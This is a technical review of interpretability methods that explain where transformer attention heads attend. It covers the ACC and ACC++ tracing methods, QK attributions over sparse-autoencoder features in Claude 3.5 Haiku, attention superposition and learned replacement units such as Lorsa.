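Head 3.0 has to detect whether two tokens are identical, so it makes sense that it compares them along many directions. Other heads use few directions, but not because a few singular values dominate, which the group also found in its later tests of singular directions. These heads also used few directions on the openings of 256 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, so the pattern isn't specific to the indirect object task.

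The directions also have some recognisable content. Franco and Crovella took the 12 source-side directions that head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space those directions span. This amount cleanly separated names from other words.

It is harder to accept Franco and Crovella's suggestion that head 4.11 needs only one direction to detect adjacent tokens. A single direction ranks the sources in the same order for every destination, except that the order reverses when the destination's component along it is negative. But a previous-token head must score token 3 above token 4 when the destination is token 4, and below it when the destination is token 5. One direction could do both only if the destination's component changed sign from each position to the next. The directions that the rule discarded therefore probably help determine which source the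 head attends to, even though they add little to that source's score.

The rule considers only one source's score, so a direction that raised every source's score equally would look important even though it would not affect attention.

### Following the signals back through the model

To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella apply the rule repeatedly, starting from a late head.

1. Check that the head is "firing", which means that it gives more than 50% of its attention to one source. Skip cases where that source is the first token of the text, because heads often attend there when they have nothing to add.
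2. Find the set $S$ of directions that carry the score.
3. Estimate how much each earlier head contributed along those directions, separately for what it wrote at the destination ($w_d$) and at the source ($w_s$):

$$c_d=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(u_k\cdot w_d),\qquad c_s=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(v_k\cdot w_s).$$

4. For each of the two tokens, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
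5. If a kept head was itself firing from the token where it wrote, repeat the steps for that head.

The contributions in step 3 are estimates. The exact share of a write at the destination is $\sigma_k(u_k\cdot w_d)(v_k\cdot x_s)$, which also depends on how much of the matching direction the source contains. The estimates leave out that factor and divide the direction's strength equally between the two tokens.

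Restricting the calculation to $S$ makes some of the known S-inhibition heads easier to identify. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions to find the heads that contributed to the queries of name movers 9.9 and 10.0, many heads in the middle layers scored highly and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. When they used only the directions in $S$, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for one of them.

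The full trace started from the three name movers and covered 256 indirect object prompts. It broadly agreed with the circuit Wang and colleagues found by path patching, including the tokens at which heads pass information. It also showed several parallel routes through the S-inhibition heads and name movers in layers 7 to 10. Its additions included head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave") and writes information that heads 4.11 and 8.6 use.

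To measure the agreement, Franco and Crovella kept only connections that appeared in more than 170 of the 256 prompts, which left 21 heads. By their count, 16 of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads could have appeared in a trace that runs backwards from the name movers. The trace contained 11 of those 16, for a precision of 0.52 (11 of 21) and a recall of 0.69 (11 of 16). If the 11 include the three name movers where the trace began, the trace contained only eight of the other 13.

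The reference circuit is incomplete, so a precision of 0.52 doesn't mean that the other ten heads are errors. Head 2.8 isn't in that circuit, but ablating its outgoing connections affected the model's performance.

### Removing a signal everywhere or at one reader

Franco and Crovella tested the traced connections by changing only the signal, the part of the writer's output that lies in the reader's selected directions. They either subtracted the signal (an ablation) or added it a second time (a boost), and made each change in two ways.

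- A **global** intervention changes the writer's output, so every later component receives the change.
- A **local** intervention changes only what one reader receives.

If three heads read the same signal, a global ablation removes it from all three, while a local ablation removes it from only one. The global ablation should therefore have the larger effect, and in some cases it did. In other cases the local ablation had the larger effect, presumably because components between the writer and the reader modify the signal. Subtracting a signal at one reader can leave behind other components' responses to it, as with the erased output of head 0.2 in GELU-4L.

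With some exceptions, ablating a traced connection lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and boosting it raised the difference. Connections with larger estimated contributions generally had larger effects. After a local intervention, the residual stream vector generally had a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 with the original, and its length typically changed by less than 1%. Because these changes were so small, the effects are unlikely to have come from pushing the model into an unusual state.

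The main exception was name mover 9.6. Local ablation of its incoming signals lowered its attention score for the expected token, as intended, but improved the model's answer, and boosting the signals made the answer worse. Global ablation of the same signals had the usual harmful effect. Franco and Crovella suggest that head 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. The local ablation result is compatible with the path patching result that head 9.6 supports the right answer, because Wang and colleagues held later heads fixed there, while local ablation lets them change.

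Franco and Crovella also ablated several connections together. Heads 0.9 and 0.11 lie on parallel routes, and globally ablating the outgoing signals of both did more damage than ablating those of either one alone. The effects often added up when connections were on parallel routes, but often did not when they were in series. This fits the traced structure, since a second cut in a series should do little once the first has stopped the signal.

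### Attention-causal communication

The second method, attention-causal communication (ACC), compares a source with its competitors (Franco and Crovella, 2025, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*). When a head attends from one token to another, ACC looks for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components for which the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

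Solving this exactly is impractical. There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and softmax is not linear. ACC limits the search to subspaces spanned by the head's singular directions. In place of softmax it uses a linear measure, which Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define as the score of a source minus the average score of all the others. For a destination that can attend to $n$ sources, this relative attention is

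$$r(d,s)=\text{score}(d,s)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq s}\text{score}(d,j).$$

Adding the same amount to every score changes neither attention nor $r$. Because $r$ is linear, it can be split exactly into a sum of terms, by direction or by writer. ACC first selects the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to $r$, then the smallest set of writers whose contributions in the subspace those directions span also add up to $r$.

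Relative attention is always positive when a source gets more than an equal share of the attention, $1/n$. In that case, $e$ raised to the source's scaled score exceeds the average of the same quantity over the other sources. That average is at least $e$ raised to the other sources' average scaled score, so the source's score must be above the average of the others.

So if removing some signals brings $r$ down to zero or below, the source can't keep more than an equal share of the head's attention. ACC guarantees this as long as the rest of the head's input stays the same, while the 2024 rule doesn't guarantee it.

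The reverse does not hold, because relative attention counts all the other scores equally, while softmax depends mainly on the highest scores. With scaled scores of 2, 3 and −5, the first source has a relative attention of 2 − (−1) = 3, but its weight is only 0.27, less than a third, because the head mostly attends to the second source.

This can also bring irrelevant writers into a trace. Suppose the scaled scores are 4, 0 and −10. The first source then has a weight of 0.98 and a relative attention of 4 − (−5) = 9. A signal that accounts for half of the −10 gets credit for 2.5 of the 9, but removing it raises the third score only to −5, which leaves the first source's weight at 0.98.

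In tests on several tasks and models, ACC's subspaces were small, and its circuits matched earlier ones about as well as circuits from established methods did. But the traces were large, averaging 639 connections per prompt in GPT-2 small and 7,086 in Gemma-2 2B on the indirect object task.

### ACC++

The third method, ACC++, produces much smaller traces. Franco and colleagues made two main changes. They treat every writer-direction pair as a separate candidate and measure each candidate's effect on the real attention weight. For one head attending from a destination to a source, the method works as follows.

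1. Split the destination's vector into what each earlier component wrote, and split each write along the head's singular directions. Each resulting candidate $i$ adds some amount $c_{ij}$ to the scaled score of every source $j$.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight of the chosen source $s$.
3. Remove the candidate with the largest estimate, add up the remaining contributions, and apply softmax again. Continue down the ranking until the weight of $s$ falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
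4. Do the same for the keys, starting from what each component wrote at the sources.

On the key side, removing a candidate means removing what that component wrote along that direction at every source, not just at $s$, because the same component may also have raised the scores of competing sources.

The estimate in step 2 is

$$\text{credit}_i=\int_0^1 a_s(t)\Big(c_{is}-\sum_j a_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)\,dt,$$

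where $a_j(t)$ is the attention weight that source $j$ would have if every score were multiplied by $t$. At $t=0$ all sources have equal weight, and at $t=1$ they have their actual weights. The bracket compares what a candidate adds to $s$ with what it adds to the sources on average, weighted by the attention they get. A candidate that adds the same amount everywhere therefore gets zero credit, and one that affects only a source with almost no attention gets very little once $t$ is large enough for that source to have lost its weight. The credits of all candidates add up to the actual weight minus $1/n$.

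Suppose there are five sources. Three candidate signals add 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the scaled score of the chosen source and nothing to the others, and a fourth adds 5 to all five. The chosen source then has a weight of 0.93, which is 0.73 above an equal share. The first three candidates get credits of 0.37, 0.27 and 0.09, and the fourth gets none. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ removes the first candidate, which lowers the weight to 0.65, and then the second, which lowers it to 0.29. The weight is now below the threshold, so ACC++ stops and reports those two signals.

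This procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Franco and colleagues rank the candidates once, before removing any, but each removal changes how much the remaining candidates matter. The removals are also calculations on the recorded scores, so they show what the head would have done with a different input but not how the rest of the model would have responded.

To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the logits of interest, such as those that favour the correct answer. It finds the signals behind each of those heads' attention decisions, moves to the heads that wrote those signals, and repeats the process until no decisions are left to explain.

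### The choice of threshold

A weight of 0.2 would be unremarkable with five sources but high with a hundred, so the threshold depends on the number of sources. Franco and colleagues collected the attention weights of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and multiplied each weight by its number of sources. In all three models, the distribution bent between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share, and this bend separates the many nearly even weights from the few concentrated ones. For the indirect object task they set the threshold at $2.5/n$, or 0.17 for a destination with 15 sources.

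This is a heuristic, and Franco and colleagues leave a more principled rule to future work. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, so the size of an ACC++ circuit partly reflects the researchers' choice of threshold. Franco and colleagues used 1.5 instead of 2.5 for prompts in several languages. With 2.5, the threshold is above 1 for any destination with fewer than three sources, so the method can't explain attention from the first two tokens of a text.

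### How much smaller the circuits are

The table compares the average size of the circuits that ACC and ACC++ trace for a single prompt.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC → ACC++ | Edges, ACC → ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |
| Gender pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 → 27 | 263 → 28 |
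| Gender pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 → 33 | 132 → 52 |
| Gender pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 → 8 | 806 → 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 → 45 | 594 → 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

The number of nodes falls by 38% to 93%, and the number of edges by 50% to 99%. The reduction is largest in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, and smallest in Pythia-160M. The node count must include some components more than once, for their activity at different tokens, because ACC's average trace has 205 nodes and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs in total.

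The signals are also narrower, with most using only one singular direction in all three tasks. ACC chose its directions and its writers separately, so it could attribute a whole multidimensional subspace to a writer that used only part of it.

A smaller circuit is an improvement only if the missing parts were unnecessary. Franco and colleagues show that the smaller sets of signals still account for the attention decisions, in the sense that removing them takes the attention weight below the threshold. This is not an independent test, because ACC++ selects signals until that happens.

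Two other comparisons are more informative. Against published reference circuits, the heads in ACC++ circuits had about the same precision and recall as those found by ACC, and the results were comparable to those of ACDC and edge attribution patching. Franco and colleagues also found that ablating and boosting subsets of the signals substantially changed the models' performance on the indirect object task, while the same interventions on random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions were small, with cosine similarities close to 0.99 between the vectors before and after. These results support the individual signals, but they don't establish that the traced circuit could produce the answer by itself, which Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion requires.

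### Connections that the traces leave out

ACC++ traces stop at MLPs. If an MLP wrote a signal that a head used, the MLP appears in the circuit, but the method doesn't identify the earlier components that caused it to write that signal. The 2024 trace left MLPs out altogether.

All three methods also explain only where a head attends, so they cover Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. This matters for the indirect object circuit because path patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads affect the S-inhibition heads mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values. In an ACC++ circuit, an edge from head 3.0 to head 7.9 would mean that head 3.0 helped determine where 7.9 attended. The edge would not represent the information about the repeated name that 7.9 then copied. A head that supplied only such information would have no edge to the head that read it.

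### Describing signals in words

Because most ACC++ signals lie along a single direction, researchers can look for other texts in which that direction is active and try to describe what those texts have in common. Franco and colleagues automated this for every signal in the circuits for 100 indirect object prompts, a total of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B.

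Because an attention score depends on both tokens, Franco and colleagues paired each signal with the direction for the other token that would raise the score most. For a signal along one singular direction $u_k$, this is the matching direction $v_k$. They then searched 10,000 texts from the Pile, in pieces of 32 tokens, for pairs of tokens with large components along the two directions.

The rest of the procedure resembled the one Cho and colleagues used on Llama 3.2-1B. One language model described the 40 strongest examples, with the destination and source tokens marked, and another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 strong and 20 random examples. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones, after a correction that limits false discoveries to 5%.

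| Model | Interpretable signals | Median accuracy | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 63% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a model's activations into recognisable parts, and the features they learned scored 0.76 in earlier work with a similar procedure. The ACC++ signals in GPT-2 small come fairly close to that score, although nobody trained them to be interpretable.

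The percentages show how many descriptions do better than chance, which is a low standard. Recall is much higher than precision in every model, so the judge also accepted many random examples. A typical description in GPT-2 small fitted about 17 of the 20 strong examples and, judging by the median precision, about 8 of the 20 random ones, so many descriptions must be too broad.

The language model that wrote the descriptions was also overconfident. It was instructed to report that it had found no valid interpretation unless it was more than 90% certain, but it reported this for less than 1% of the signals in each model studied. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive because they depend on a language model's judgment.

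The evidence for a signal's description can come from text very different from the prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", head 8.6 sends name mover 9.9 a signal described as the second element in a parallel pair or sequence. This seems to fit "Kelly", the second of the two names, although the strongest examples from the Pile are mostly code and mathematics, such as a variable "a2" that follows "a1". The description may still be right, since a model could use the same direction for second items of any kind. Testing it would require reordering items in new prompts and checking whether the signal changes as predicted.

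Franco and colleagues used a stronger language model to describe the signals in their diagrams of whole circuits, and another model to help select the most important paths. One diagram traces how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It includes a signal for the word "Dallas" and another for phrases of the form "X containing Y". Such diagrams are easier to read than the full traces, but the percentages in the table don't measure how reliable the diagrams' labels are.

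## Describing what heads read in learned features

With ACC++, researchers first find a signal and then look for words to describe it. They can also work in the opposite order, by learning a large set of recognisable features and then writing each attention score in terms of them. Anthropic's interpretability team has done this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

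A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define it for an activation vector $x$ as

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j f_j\, v_j.$$

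ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, and $v_j$ is the feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_j$, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. There are usually more features than dimensions, so the feature directions, unlike singular directions, can't all be perpendicular to each other.

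A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

Since nobody knows a model's true features, low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found them. Makelov and colleagues therefore compared autoencoders for GPT-2 small with feature sets built from the known names and name order in indirect object prompts. The autoencoder features were interpretable, but editing them controlled the model's answer less well than editing the constructed ones. When two properties mattered, the autoencoder sometimes learned only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. It also tended to split a yes-or-no property into many features with no clear meaning.

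### What frozen attention leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLPs with a transcoder and traced one prediction back through the transcoder's features. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the predicted token, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The method adds an error term for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026), so the replacement matches the original model exactly, but only on the prompt being traced.

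The edges are linear because researchers freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales. With the weights frozen, the graph can't explain why heads attend to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally". The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting".

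An edge also sums the effects of all the heads that carried it, so it doesn't show which heads were involved. Both omissions are still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freeze the attention weights in the same way.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. They write the vectors at the destination and the source as features, a constant bias and an error:

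$$x_d = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + e_d, \qquad x_s = \sum_j g_j v_j + b + e_s.$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of features at the two tokens. Substituting both sums into the attention score gives

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each measures how much one query-side part and one key-side part together add to the score. Once the researcher freezes any normalisation, the terms sum exactly to the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used features to explain attention, but Kamath and colleagues explored the idea in more depth.

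In a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue. The prompt ends after the second "Aunt Mary", and Haiku adds "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the kind of pattern they found for attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

| At "Mary" (query) | Follows "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | Any name | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "Mary" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
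| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Error | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The attention score is 10, and terms that include an error contribute 1 of that. The head matches "Mary" with the token that followed it earlier, and separately matches one aunt's name with another. Because of the bias term, the head favours names whatever the destination is.

One singular direction could not produce this table. It contributes a rank-one term, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. If that term produced both the 4 and the 3, the two entries in the row of one and the column of the other would also be nonzero. Kamath and colleagues found no strong cross terms and concluded that the interaction has rank at least two.

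### Head loadings and checkpoints

QK attributions explain one head's attention to one token, but a large model has many heads and most of them are irrelevant to a given edge. To find the heads that matter, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading. For a source feature with activation $f_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature in the next layer with activation $f_t$ and direction $v_t$,

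$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t\,\big(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\; a^h_{ds}.$$

The bracket measures how well the head's OV matrix turns the source feature into the target feature, and $a^h_{ds}$ is the head's attention weight. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3, a head with a bracket of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. A head with a bracket of zero has a loading of zero even if its weight is 0.9, because its OV matrix does not turn the source feature into the target feature.

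The formula requires that each route along an edge pass through only one head. Features in a transcoder graph can be many layers apart, with too many routes between them to check one by one. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so each edge spans one layer and a longer route appears as a chain of features that researchers can inspect. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to an edge in parallel.

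The team tried three kinds of checkpoint. Two replaced attention layers or their outputs with learned features, and small errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graph. The third used autoencoders on the residual stream itself and had less error, but it leaves the MLPs in the calculation. A transcoder makes the path through an MLP linear. Without one, researchers have to use the MLP's gradient on the prompt, and the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for inputs very close to that prompt.

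### Induction with names

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one part of the score in the heads with the largest loadings favours any name, and another part favours names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the keys of the selected heads. The information that the heads could copy from "Sally" stayed the same. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The feature therefore helps determine where the heads attend, which the frozen graph could not have shown.

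The intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head begins attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. The larger set may therefore include heads that matter mainly after the intervention.

An earlier group of heads moves the aunt information to "Sally". In the textbook induction circuit, a previous-token head does this by attending one position back. Here, most of the attention score came from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt". These heads may also use position, but Kamath and colleagues left it out of their analysis, so their account can't explain how the model would choose between two aunts mentioned earlier.

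### Opposites and multiple choice

When given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand". The older graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but didn't show how the model got from one to the other. Using head loadings, the researchers traced these edges to a limited group of heads. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

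In the multiple-choice case, the model was asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The relevant heads match a query feature, which represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They also tend, more weakly, to attend to correct answers in any context because of the query-side bias. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature at B and adding it at A or C, and report that the results supported it.

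The analysis could not fully explain how the model decides that 1945 is correct. The feature seems to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid what other tokens contributed.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that a feature marking the correct option can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark any of them as correct, because a token can't receive information from later ones. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 98.6% of one set of questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In this model and two smaller Llama models, each tested on a different kind of question, the heads with the largest direct effects were nearly the same for both orders.

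This is a good argument that the feature doesn't explain every case, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the question comes first. The same head could read different signals in the two formats. The Llama comparison only ranked heads, while the Haiku experiments changed the signal.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later found that one of Haiku's answer-selection heads has a broader function. On ordinary text, it matches content the model has marked as relevant with a destination where the model is about to produce that content. It does this when the model classifies the sentiment of a text and when it follows a dialogue between two speakers. The "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. "Correct answer" is therefore an accurate label for what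 the head reads on the quiz prompt, but it is too narrow to describe what the head reads in general.

### Heads that check whether a statement fits

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features that led to these two answers received strong input from similar features on the word "banana", so the sources of the edges didn't explain why the answers differed.

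The heads that carried the edges distinguished colours that fit "banana" from colours that don't. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which attend there when they don't. Pairing yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and pairing red with banana did the opposite. A graph that sums over heads would lose this distinction.

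On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one such head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough for "No".

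The same heads responded to arithmetic. For "18+5=23", the query side had a feature for numbers that go up in steps of 5, which matched the 5 in the sum. When the prompt had a 6 instead of the 5, the discordance heads attended more. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the sum, or recalls a banana's colour, and then compares the result with the statement. They did not establish how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

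### A feature that an earlier head supplied

Luger and colleagues traced a case in which one head's output determined where another head attended. In Haiku, they studied a middle-layer head that tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

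The QK matrix produces this preference. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine of +0.17 (after removing what all countries or all cities share). After the head turns them into queries and keys, the cosine is −0.47.

In one ordinary text, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The QK attributions explained why. The largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" by attending from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation. This K-composition would be very hard to guess from the attention pattern alone.

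Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with the other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27. So a match with Zambia suppresses attention, but the high weight for Ivory Coast must also depend on something else. Luger and colleagues consider the mismatch rule only part of what this head does.

### Attention superposition

A head may not be the right unit to study, because it can have several unrelated functions, and a function may need several heads, none of which performs it alone. Researchers call the spreading of a function across heads attention superposition, by analogy with MLPs, where a model can represent more features than it has neurons. Some also use the term when one head has several functions.

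An early head in Haiku is a clear example of one head with several functions. Earlier work had linked it to measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours.

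An attention head can carry several kinds of content without superposition, because it can write each along a different direction and a later head can read each one separately. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, a later component can't distinguish them from that neuron's output alone.

Evidence that one function uses several heads is less direct. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained features that could each move information through a weighted mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. In a second experiment, one autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some functions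 also involve heads in different layers.

Jermyn and colleagues concluded that superposition across heads and layers is likely. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, still had no confirmed example from a real language model. As confirmation, they want to see a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are considered together. A compact description that uses several heads is not enough, because the heads might just be doing similar work.

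### Learned units in place of heads

Researchers have tried several ways to learn better units than heads. They differ mainly in what they do with the attention weights.

| Method | What it learns | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | features of a layer's combined output | unexplained |
| Multi-token transcoder | features that travel through a mixture of heads | taken from the model, unexplained |
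| Low-rank sparse attention | thousands of narrow heads | computed by new QK matrices |
| QK diagonalisation | matching pairs of query and key features | the target of the training |

Autoencoders on attention outputs are the easiest to train, and Jermyn and colleagues found most of the resulting features interpretable. Adding these features to attribution graphs showed the layer and token at which attention had acted. But the features helped less than the team had expected, because one could often guess them from the older graph.

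A multi-token transcoder computes features at the source, moves them using a weighted combination of the model's own attention patterns, and decodes them at the destination. Each feature has a fixed set of weights over heads, so researchers can see where its information comes from and where it goes. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Some features depended mainly on known induction heads, and many of those features shared nearly the same mixture of heads. The method can't explain the attention patterns because it takes them from the model.

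Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) also learns new patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of units that read and write one direction each. Unit $h$ adds $z^h_d\,w^h_O$ to the stream at the destination, where

$$z^h_d = \sum_s a^h_{ds}\,\big(w^h_V\cdot x_s\big),$$

and only the most active units at each token write anything. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active.

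These units include narrower versions of known heads, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you". Two of Pythia's original heads share this function almost equally, but both are recognisable induction heads, so the example wouldn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard for superposition. About a quarter of all the units, including this one, draw on several heads.

In Llama, several units together can identify a number. For "36+62=", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

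Lorsa units and autoencoder features scored similarly on automatic tests of interpretability on Pythia. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Most Lorsa units never became active, which wasted much of the computation. In its software library *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS attributes such inactive features mainly to the low rank of attention outputs.

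Lorsa doesn't fully explain attention either. Quality dropped when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the QK matrices, so they kept the original 64 dimensions in Pythia and let 64 units share each matrix. Units that share a matrix have the same attention pattern and may not be separate mechanisms. In early attempts, He and colleagues also found no Lorsa units connected by Q- or K-composition, although the original heads of other models have such connections.

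QK diagonalisation models attention patterns directly by learning one list of features for queries and another for keys. Each query feature interacts only with its counterpart in the key list, and the sum of these interactions, after softmax, should match the original head's attention. When each feature was a single direction, Jermyn and colleagues could not match the patterns well with a reasonably small number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention, however many features the researchers allowed. Some were quite specific, such as one for repeated surnames. The team moved on to features with several dimensions, since single directions may be too simple to explain where a head attends.

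### Simpler attention and public tools

Researchers can also retrain the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this for GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attribution than in the original. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty before retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. The graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may use a different mechanism even if both predict text equally well.

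Two other methods need less training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds the subspace for a chosen feature without an autoencoder, by comparing queries and keys that differ only in that feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses existing autoencoder features and identifies, from the weights alone, which of them could strongly direct a head's attention in the next layer, as queries or as keys.

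Since 2026, people outside these teams have been able to run such analyses. In February, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa units for the attention layers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public website that draws graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa unit, the website lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Luger and colleagues open-sourced their tool's interface, with a demonstration that covers every head of Gemma 3 1B. Users have to supply their own software to compute QK attributions for a new model.

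### Errors, labels and competing tokens

The main benefit of learned features is that researchers can describe in words what a head matched, then test that description by changing the feature for that head alone. The description's reliability depends partly on what the features fail to capture.

An autoencoder's overall reconstruction error can be low even when the error for a particular head is large. Suppose the stream's vector is $(10,1)$ and the autoencoder reconstructs it as $(10,0)$. The squared error is only about 1% of the vector's squared length, but a head that reads only the second coordinate gets 0 instead of 1. The missing part goes into the QK attributions as error terms, which keep the sum exact but have no known interpretation.

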